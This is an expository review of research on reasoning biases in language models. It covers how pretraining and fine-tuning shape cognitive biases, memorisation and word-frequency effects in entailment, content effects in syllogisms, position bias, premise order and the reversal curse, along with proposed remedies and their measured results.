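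Prompts did little to help in the 2024 paper. On a set of questions about celebrities, Llama 2 7B had a hallucination rate of 83 per cent, and repeating the neglected condition in the prompt left the rate unchanged. Asking for a chain of thought lowered it to 79 per cent, while contrastive decoding lowered it to 69 per cent. All the models in these comparisons are small and old by current standards, and none is a reasoning model.

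### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

A different experiment can show whether a bias comes from pretraining or later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each one separately on each of the two instruction datasets that developers had originally used to tune them. They call this design cross-tuning. If the instruction data cause the biases, models tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes them, the similarity should be between models built on the same pretrained model.

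The team repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training data and the starting values of the added weights, producing 12 models. They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to the same prompt plus something that might sway a person. In a test of anchoring, for example, they first asked whether the allocation to some purpose should be more than 74 per cent, then asked how much it should be. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

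The team treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretraining were on average 11 per cent closer together than models with different pretraining. Sharing an instruction dataset made models only 4 per cent closer. An algorithm sorted the models into two groups without information about their origin, and the groups matched the division by pretraining with two exceptions.

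The groups still overlap heavily. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data. Random seeds also mattered. Averaged over three seeds, the new models' bias scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A bias measured in one fine-tuned model may therefore be partly due to chance in that training run.

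Before fine-tuning, the two pretrained models showed little sign of some of these biases. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 on valid arguments. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the datasets were swapped, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. Fine-tuning made the bias visible, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a bias that is already visible, such as the effect of word frequency on judgments of entailment.

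Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases, but pretraining includes more than data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text. Architecture is a less likely explanation because the team found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose architectures are much more alike. However, the team did not vary how often anything appeared in the training text in either comparison, so the results cannot separate the effect of imbalance from the effects of the text's other properties.

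### Biases that appear after pretraining

Not every bias follows this pattern. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares the pretrained and chat versions of seven models on questions about geopolitical events, in English, French and Chinese. It finds that their geopolitical bias arises in the training stages after pretraining, and that the language of the prompt can amplify it.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found both patterns in a single model. They gave Olmo 3 7B 4,442 requests for a free choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and repeated each one 30 times. They also put every request into 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the same answer dominated in both forms, and shallow if it largely disappeared in the new settings.

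| Stage of training | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| All later stages | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep preferences were mostly present after pretraining, while shallow ones became more numerous at every later stage, including preference training. An automatic search for better prompts reduced shallow preferences by 5.8 points but deep ones by only 1.6. Vo and colleagues also searched the instruction data for examples that might have taught the model its favourite answers, but could trace only a small fraction of those answers to a particular example.

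Fine-tuning can trigger a bias that is absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In most models they tested, several kinds of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The pretrained models already had these heads, and fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations was enough to activate them in chat. None of those conversations contained a hint, so counting hints in the fine-tuning data would not have revealed the cause.

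### Tracing abilities to parts of the corpus

Researchers can also use training-data attribution, which works back from a model's answers to the documents that shaped them. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Olmo 3 7B using gradients, which describe how small changes to each weight would alter the loss on a piece of text. Training on a document should help the model answer a test question if both require similar weight changes to lower the loss, and hurt if they require opposite changes.

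Scores for single documents are noisy, so the team averaged them within 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They compared four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA, on reasoning about everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, on scientific reasoning; and two sets of MMLU questions, one on knowledge of social science and one on knowledge of science and technology.

SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the categories had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other test, while the other three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Texts about literature in a customer-support format helped most with SocialIQA, at 16 standard deviations above the average category, but were 7.3 standard deviations below average for social-science knowledge.

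Matlin and colleagues checked the link by unlearning, because similar gradients do not prove that a model needs a document. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared forgetting the 200 most influential documents with forgetting 1,000 random ones, according to the project's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026). The table shows the median additional accuracy lost from forgetting the influential documents rather than the random ones.

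| Test | Extra loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check clearly succeeded on only one of the four tests. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the supposedly influential ones. The team fairly calls this partial validation. The results support the claim that social reasoning depends on particular kinds of text, but they do not establish the same for scientific reasoning.

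The study also provides little evidence about the effects of imbalance, because its design removes the imbalance in the corpus. The largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but to get stable estimates, the team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each and averaged the influence per document. The scores therefore show what kind of text helps, but not what happens when a model sees far more of one kind than another.

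### Order effects without any data

Architecture is the main rival explanation for errors that depend on the order of information in the prompt. In each layer of a language model, causal masking restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this masking favours early positions whatever the words are.

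Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token is an even mixture of all three. In the second layer it averages the three again, but the second token is now half made of the first. The average therefore counts the first token more than once, and the first token's share of the mixture grows with each layer.

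| Layers | Share from token 1 | Share from token 2 | Share from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

Wu and colleagues show that with enough layers the first token's share approaches 100 per cent, even when the weights are unequal. Their proof leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues include these connections and find that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. In networks of realistic depth, influence is often U-shaped, with the beginning and end of a prompt having more influence than the middle.

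The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from untrained networks. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports the U-shape in models with their initial weights and finds that ordinary pretraining does not remove it. Imbalance cannot have caused a pattern that exists before the model has seen any text. Training may still change this pattern. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) argues that training determines which positions gain or lose influence, while residual connections separately favour the end of the prompt.

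Architecture cannot explain most of the errors that researchers attribute to frequency. Causal masking depends only on a token's position, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 turns "otters" into "others", or why errors increase as the imbalance grows from 10:1 to 100:1 when the prompts have the same form. It could contribute to the length effect in the law of overshadowing, since a single distinguishing word may have less influence in a longer prompt even if the training data are balanced. It could well also explain why models gave extra weight to recent coin flips.

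## Familiar conclusions and word frequency in logical inference

In a test of logical inference, the prompt contains all the information needed to answer. For example, if one team defeated another, a reader can infer that the two teams played each other without knowing anything about either team. A model's answer should not depend on what it learned about the teams from its training text, but experiments since 2023 show that it often does, and that the frequency of the verbs also matters.

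### The entailment task

A statement, called the premise, entails another, called the hypothesis, if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Defeating a team entails playing it, but not the reverse, so researchers call this pair directional. Such pairs are a demanding test because a model that relies only on the similarity between two sentences would give the same answer in both directions.

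In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 65B, PaLM 540B and GPT-3.5 on 1,784 directional items from the Levy/Holt dataset, half of them true entailments. In each item, the premise and the hypothesis link the same two names, so the answer depends only on their predicates, which are verb phrases such as "played". The researchers gave each model four solved examples before every question.

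They suspected that models have two biases. A model with attestation bias labels a conclusion as following from a premise because it has memorized the conclusion as true. A model with relative frequency bias does so because the conclusion's wording is more common than the premise's. Either bias can produce right answers, as these examples of attestation bias show.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | Answer from memory alone |
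|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Yes | Yes |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | No | Yes |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | No | No |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | Yes | No |

### Memory of the conclusion

McKenna and colleagues could not search the models' training text, so they showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They counted a hypothesis as attested if the model answered "true". That answer is only indirect evidence of what the training text contained.

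They then replaced the predicate in each premise with a random one that fit the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The hypothesis stays the same, so any memory the model has of it is unaffected, but the correct answer becomes "no" for almost every item.

GPT-3.5 still accepted 41.3 per cent of these items when the hypothesis was attested and 18.8 per cent when it was not, so false entailments were 2.2 times as likely for attested hypotheses. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Neither of those models was trained further after pretraining, so the bias does not depend on instruction tuning or preference training.

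A manual check found that 9.6 per cent of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. These cases could explain part of the difference, but only if they occurred mainly with attested hypotheses.

This bias could affect a model that answers questions from a document. If asked about a company's rulebook, for example, the model might present a rule it remembers from other text as the company's own.

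### Replacing the names

If a model relies on remembered statements, changing the names should disrupt its answers even when the logic stays the same. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other exporter and food. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", with rare real names, or with common real names. The table shows recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model accepted.

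| Names in the sentences | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

All three models accepted fewer true entailments once the names changed. Common names lowered recall more than rare ones did, even though the new sentences, such as one about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples, were unlikely to appear in any training text. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work like an index to memorized statements, and that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model becomes at drawing new inferences about it. Familiar items were easier for models in the number and cipher tasks, but familiarity hurts here because the memorized statements are irrelevant to the question.

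The pattern is less clear in RTE-1, an older dataset with longer and more varied sentences. There, LLaMA's recall rose by 8 points with rare names, and PaLM's fell by only about 2 points with either kind of real name.

### Word frequency as a shortcut

To test for relative frequency bias, the team estimated how common each predicate was in training text. As a proxy, they used its average frequency from 1950 to 2019 in Google N-grams, which counts phrases in digitised books. They removed the names, compared the frequencies of the two predicates, and discarded the third of items where the frequencies were closest.

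They combined random premises with placeholder names, so the models had no reason, from logic or memory, to accept the hypothesis. The models still accepted it more often when its predicate was more common than the premise's: 1.6 times as often for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

Frequency is a partly valid cue for entailment, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. "Sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and found that general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs linked to them. In the Levy/Holt dataset, the hypothesis predicate is about 2.4 times as frequent as the premise predicate when the entailment holds, but slightly less frequent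 when it does not.

A model that follows word frequency will therefore often be right, both in ordinary text and on the test. The cue fails when the more specific predicate is the more common one. It also fails under negation, which reverses the direction of entailment, so "Ann did not run" entails "Ann did not sprint".

### Training on entailment data

Developers can train a model further on entailment questions, which usually raises its scores. Cheng and colleagues examined what four models learned from such training. They divided the Levy/Holt dataset into items where relying on word frequency gives the right answer and items where it gives the wrong one, then scored the models on both. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs from that of the normalised scores below.

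| Model | Frequency right, before | Frequency right, after | Frequency wrong, before | Frequency wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Almost all the improvement came on items where word frequency already favored the right answer. The gap between these items and the others tripled for Mistral 7B, from 8 to 25 points, but grew by only 2 points for Llama 3 70B.

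The training data consisted of hypotheses that are false in the real world but follow from their premises, so remembering facts would not have helped. But in the true entailments, the hypothesis predicate was nearly six times as frequent as the premise predicate, which made frequency a more useful shortcut. Training on two standard entailment datasets also widened the gap for the two 8B models by 1 to 4 points, mainly by lowering scores where frequency was misleading.

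Cheng and colleagues did not train a comparison model on data with balanced frequencies, and the items where frequency misleads may also be harder for other reasons. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this training favours one kind of item, but weaker evidence that word frequency is the cause.

### What the biases cost, and what masking names changes

McKenna and colleagues used a normalised score to measure how much each bias hurts performance. Random answers score 0 and perfect answers score 100. The score is based on the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of accepted items that are correct against the share of true entailments accepted, as the threshold for accepting an entailment varies. The table compares items where each bias gives the right answer with items where it gives the wrong one.

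| Model and names | Attestation right | Attestation wrong | Frequency right | Frequency wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM, original | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA, placeholders | 52.1 | 34.4 | 55.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5, placeholders | 67.1 | 18.8 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| PaLM, placeholders | 58.1 | 46.6 | 59.9 | 47.3 |

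With the original names, GPT-3.5 judged entailment well when its memory favored the correct answer and did little better than random when it did not. Overall accuracy would not have shown this difference, because Levy/Holt contains many items of both kinds. The gaps were still 47 to 59 points when the team defined attestation by a majority vote of the three models, so the effect was not due to the quirks of one model's memory. In a smaller test, GPT-4 also did worse on items where either bias led to the wrong answer.

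Masking the names with placeholders, a simple prompt-level method, reduced the average attestation gap from about 60 points to 26 but widened the average frequency gap from 10.1 to 16.1. Without names to trigger recall, the models seem to have relied more on the predicates, including how common they were.

Masking also removed helpful information. GPT-3.5 gained 8 points where its memory was misleading but lost 18 where its memory was correct. LLaMA benefited more, gaining 26 points and losing 13. Masking is therefore most useful when a document is likely to contradict what a model remembers, as with an invented scenario or a recently changed rule.

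### Telling the model to ignore truth

As a remedy, McKenna and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and added, "Ignore the veracity of these statements." On the random-premise test, false entailments fell from 41.3 to 39.0 per cent for attested hypotheses and from 18.8 to 17.6 per cent for the others.

The ratio between the two rates stayed at 2.2. The instruction made the model slightly less likely to accept any entailment, but did not reduce its reliance on memory. Like a general instruction to avoid bias, it described the error without giving the model another way to reach the answer. The team tested only one wording on one model, which is now several generations old.

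### Explicit Inductive Inference

Another remedy uses the model's memory. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that attestation bias does little harm when the premise is true. If a true premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis must also be true, so a model that only checks whether the hypothesis is true will give the right answer.

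Take the question whether "lions are fed on hay" entails "lions eat hay". It does, but a model may say no because lions do not eat hay. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model what kinds of thing the names refer to. Here, an animal is fed on a food.
2. Ask it for true statements of the same form, such as "cows are fed on hay" and "pandas are fed on bamboo".
3. Put each new pair to the model as a separate question, such as whether cows eat hay if they are fed on hay, and record the probability it gives to "true".
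4. Average the probabilities.

The first step matters because a predicate's meaning can depend on the names around it. For example, "kills" implies "cures" when a medicine kills a disease, but not when a person kills an animal.

Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 20 per cent for the original question about lions, but 95 per cent for cows and 93 per cent for pandas. The average for cows and pandas is 94 per cent, so the method correctly accepts the entailment.

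The reverse entailment, from eating a food to being fed it, does not hold, because wild animals find their own food. The new premises might be "cows eat hay", "owls eat mice" and "sharks eat seals". The model might assign "true" a probability of 90 per cent for cows, 20 per cent for owls and 10 per cent for sharks, an average of 40 per cent. If it had produced only examples about farm animals, the average would have been high and the answer wrong. The method needs varied examples because one true hypothesis does not prove an entailment.

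Liu and colleagues tested the method on the directional items in Levy/Holt, usually with about ten new premises per question. The table gives normalised scores.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.9 | 36.7 |
| Direct question with names masked | 25.9 | 35.1 |
| One new premise | 31.2 | 41.9 |
| All new premises | 35.5 | 50.9 |

A single new premise worked better than either direct question, and adding more premises generally helped. Llama 3's score rose from 0 to 23.8 and GPT-3.5's from 0 to 10.0 on items where memory gives the wrong answer, but their scores fell by 11 and 26 points, respectively, on items where memory gives the right answer. The overall score could still rise because it depends on how well a model ranks all the items together.

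The direct questions were a weak baseline because Liu and colleagues gave the models no solved examples. McKenna and colleagues gave an older version of GPT-3.5 four solved examples, and it scored 49.2 on a separate set of Levy/Holt items. The models and items differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the method might help less when the prompt already includes solved examples.

Explicit Inductive Inference also introduced a frequency bias. When asked directly, both models did better on items where word frequency points to the wrong answer, by 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for Llama 3. With the method, they did worse on those items, by 20 and 10 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method favours well-known names, which may strengthen the bias. Only 220 items were misleading in this way, so these figures are less certain than the overall scores.

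The method also takes a lot of GPU time. With Llama 3, writing the new premises for the whole test took about 100 hours, while judging them took 6. The method works only on sentences whose names can change without affecting the logic, which rules out many ordinary arguments.

### Believable conclusions in syllogisms

Levy/Holt tests the meaning of single predicates, while a syllogism tests whether a model can combine two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever both premises are. Consider the argument "Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays." Its conclusion is believable, but the argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept it, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

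*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, on new problems of this kind. A content effect is a difference in accuracy that depends on what an argument is about, when only its form should matter. Every model was more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The main error was accepting believable conclusions too readily. When a conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most models depended more on whether the argument was valid.

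The effect depends on how difficult the inference is. Given the premise that puddles are bigger than seas, the models almost always chose "seas are smaller than puddles" over the believable alternative, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. The formula for combining prior and evidence would predict this, because the prior matters less when the model can extract a decisive clue from the prompt.

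Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may copy mistakes from the people who wrote their training text, or they may learn to expect believable statements because most text is believable. Only the second explanation depends on imbalance in the training data. The team did not vary that data, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Measuring the effect in newer models

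Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms from simple categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. They define the content effect as the average of two differences:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

Each term is the model's accuracy on that kind of argument. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

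| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |

For direct answers, the differences were 39.1 and 30.5 points, which average to a content effect of 34.8 points. Asking for a chain of thought reduced it to under 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, it fell from 21 points to under 2.

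The team also averaged a model's internal activations when it called arguments valid and when it called them invalid. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the network that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The validity direction was much more similar to the plausibility direction than to directions for unrelated concepts such as harmlessness. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations could change whether a model called an argument valid, which shows that the similarity affects its answers. Models in which the two directions were more similar also had larger content effects.

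A chain of thought does not always reduce the bias toward believable conclusions. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often showed the same bias, using plausible-looking logic to support a believable conclusion.

The strongest models of 2025 made almost no such errors. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments and compared accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict. The gap was under 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, but 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

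The large gaps are harder to interpret. Half the arguments use nonsense words, and the team counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, the set has 58 valid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions and 18 with believable ones. A program that called every argument invalid would score 78 per cent where logic and belief agree and 26 per cent where they conflict, a 52-point gap with no beliefs involved. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 per cent of valid arguments, so most of its gap probably reflects a tendency to reject arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because a program that always gives the same answer has a content effect of zero.

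The prompts did not clearly improve accuracy in this test. Adding four solved examples, including one with a believable conclusion that did not follow from its premises, lowered average accuracy from 82.7 to 79.1 per cent. Asking the models to think step by step made no clear difference, but the same prompt told them to reply with exactly one word, which prevented ordinary models from writing out their reasoning.

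### Separating form from content

A more direct remedy is to separate an argument's form from its content. SemEval, an annual series of shared tests for language software, made this the aim of Task 11 in 2026. Teams had to judge whether syllogisms were valid regardless of their plausibility, with some of the test in 12 languages. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the scoring formula was:

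score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the main English test. Their system used fixed text patterns and a language model to convert each argument into its logical form, then looked that form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar system that rewrites each argument in abstract form before a fixed program checks whether it is valid. Both systems avoid the bias without changing the model's weights, by taking the logical decision away from the model. They work because syllogisms have so few valid forms, an advantage that most everyday arguments lack.

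Small models can convert statements into logical formulas even when they reason poorly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that Qwen 3 4B had a large content effect on its own but was useful when paired with a program that proves logical statements. The model wrote formulas better in LaTeX, a typesetting language, than in the prover's own notation. Here the imbalance in training data helped, because LaTeX is common in training text.

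The same paper warns that the scoring formula is too sensitive for a small test. If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 98 per cent accuracy and a content effect of 2 points scores only 47. A few errors that happen to fall in the same group can therefore halve a system's score.

A prompt can also have the model do the whole task itself. In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) use a prompt to guide large models through a reasoning schema and report a substantially smaller content effect.

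### When models favour form over meaning

Reasoning models may now err in the opposite direction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments where formal logic and ordinary judgment disagree. One argument starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this argument, but it is valid in classical logic because a conditional with a false first half counts as true.

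The reasoning models gave the answer that follows from formal logic on almost every argument of this kind. Ordinary models that wrote a chain of thought often came closer to everyday judgment, even when they were built from the same pretrained model as the reasoning models. This suggests that the difference comes from later training, and it means that a prompt designed to make a model more formal could make some answers worse.

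Telling the models to consider plausibility, relevance and common sense moved every model's answers part of the way towards everyday judgment. Answers from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still matched formal logic about as often as they matched everyday judgment.

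## Word order and indirect phrasing, and a prompt that restates the facts

A syllogism test presents all the premises before it asks about the conclusion. But in ordinary writing, people often state a conclusion before they have given every reason for it, and they leave some facts for readers to work out. *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind *Explicit Inductive Inference*) argues that both habits cause reasoning biases in models that learn from such text.

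Liu and colleagues start from the view that people use language mainly to share thoughts, not to think. Writers order and word a sentence to suit its readers, so it may not follow the steps from premises to conclusion. A model may absorb these habits of expression along with the reasoning. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch between expression and reasoning the language-thought gap.

### A conclusion stated before its second premise

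In their example, a heated gas expands at constant pressure, but in a sealed rigid container its volume stays the same and the pressure rises. The conclusion that the gas expands therefore depends on two premises, one about temperature and one about pressure. A writer can put the premise about pressure before or after the conclusion.

| Order | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Premise, premise, conclusion | Heating a gas at constant pressure makes it expand. |
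| Premise, conclusion, premise | Heating a gas makes it expand if the pressure stays constant. |

Both sentences mean the same, but with the second, a model in pretraining must predict "expand" before it reaches the condition about pressure. Liu and colleagues show that the model then learns this distribution:

Pr(L<sub>A</sub> | L<sub>1</sub>) = Σ Pr(C<sub>1</sub> | L<sub>1</sub>) × Pr(C<sub>2</sub>) × Pr(A | C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>) × Pr(L<sub>A</sub> | A, L<sub>1</sub>)

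C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the premises about temperature and pressure, and A is the conclusion. L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>A</sub> are the words that express the first premise and the conclusion. The sum runs over every combination of C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and A. The result is a marginal distribution, meaning it averages over an unknown, here the pressure.

The important factor is Pr(C<sub>2</sub>), how common each pressure condition is overall. If the sentence had mentioned the pressure first, the model could instead have used Pr(C<sub>2</sub> | L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>), the probability of each condition given what the text says about it.

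Suppose that 90 per cent of the heated gases in the training text are at constant pressure and the rest are in rigid containers. After "Heating a gas makes it", the best prediction gives "expand" a probability of 90 per cent. The model may make the same prediction even when a prompt says that the container is rigid, following the proportions in its training text and failing to use the fact that determines the answer.

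Averaging over the pressure is correct before the second premise appears, and becomes an error only if the model still does it afterwards. The proof does not establish that a model will. An appendix to the same paper shows that a model learns to use both premises from sentences that state both first. A model that has seen plenty of each kind of sentence could learn to predict correctly in each case. If sentences with both premises first were rare, training would only weakly favour using the second premise, but Liu and colleagues did not count how often writers use each order or train models on different mixtures of the two.

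### The order of premises in a prompt

Researchers had already found that models are sensitive to order. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on the same problems with the premises in different orders. The models did best when the premises followed the order of the steps in the solution. When the order forced a reader to go back and forth through the description, performance fell by more than 30 per cent. The effect also appeared in mathematical problems. People have preferences about order too, but the models were much more sensitive to it.

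Liu and colleagues say their theory can explain this result. The 2024 paper lists model design, the training objective and the mix of training data as possible causes, but does not establish the cause. Causal masking could also contribute, since it produces order effects even in untrained networks.

Models that learned from similar text often prefer different orders, which is evidence against a common order in training text being the main cause. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules that allow exceptions, such as concluding that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds fly. Without solved examples in the prompt, models usually did better when the fact about the individual came before the general rule, but with solved examples, many did better when the rule came first. On inferences that chain two statements, putting the specific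 premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0 to about 80 per cent but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on problems where a psychological theory predicts that people will commit fallacies. Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced the fallacies in most of the models, and it has a similar effect on people. The models could have learned this sensitivity to order from human writing, but neither study measured which order is more common in training text.

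These results suggest that a user who knows how to solve a problem but wants a model to do it can help the model by listing the facts in the order the solution needs them. The best order is harder to choose when the user does not know the solution.

### The reversal curse

Word order in training text also affects which facts a model can recall. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails to answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model that learned from the invented sentence "The composer of *The Glass Harbour* is Ada Lund" might be able to say who composed the opera but not which opera Ada Lund composed.

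Next-token prediction may explain this. The sentence trains the model to predict Lund from the opera, but not the opera from Lund. If nearly every text about a fact mentions the same item first, the training data is imbalanced in direction, even though the fact holds in both directions.

In the gas example, the second premise is in the prompt but the model gives it too little weight, so a prompt that draws attention to the premise might help. The reversal curse is different because the missing fact is not in the prompt. Including the original sentence in the prompt can supply that fact, but asking the model to restate the prompt cannot.

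### The cost of misreading a premise

The second half of the argument is about prompts that contain every premise but express one indirectly. "Bob comes to the room" and "a man comes to the room" both convey that a man came in, but the first conveys it only through the name Bob. In four steps, Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much worse a model's predictions become when it misses such information. They assume that the model would reason perfectly if it understood both premises, so the bound measures only the effect of misreading.

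1. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the correct reading of both premises. Its prediction is then a mixture: p × (the correct distribution) + (1 − p) × (its prediction after a misreading).
2. Subtract this mixture from the correct distribution. What remains is (1 − p) × (the correct distribution − the prediction after a misreading).
3. Add up the sizes of these differences over all possible answers. This total is called the variational distance, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no possible answer. If V is the distance between the correct distribution and the prediction after a misreading, the distance between the correct distribution and the model's actual prediction is (1 − p)V.
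4. Apply Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It states that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is at least half the square of their variational distance. Here the divergence is the extra cross-entropy loss that the model incurs by predicting the wrong distribution.

The result is:

extra loss ≥ (1 − p)² × V² ÷ 2

Suppose the correct distribution gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent, while a model that has misread a premise gives it 30 per cent. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" each differ by 0.6, so V is 1.2. The table shows the bound and the exact extra loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

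| Probability of understanding both premises | Model's probability of "yes" | Lower bound | Exact extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 66% | 0.115 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 48% | 0.353 | 0.401 |

Reducing p from 0.9 to 0.6 makes a misreading four times as likely and raises the bound sixteenfold, because the formula squares 1 − p. The bound also depends on V, which is zero if a misreading leads to the same answer as a correct reading. A model can therefore misread many prompts without visible error, as long as its default answer is right.

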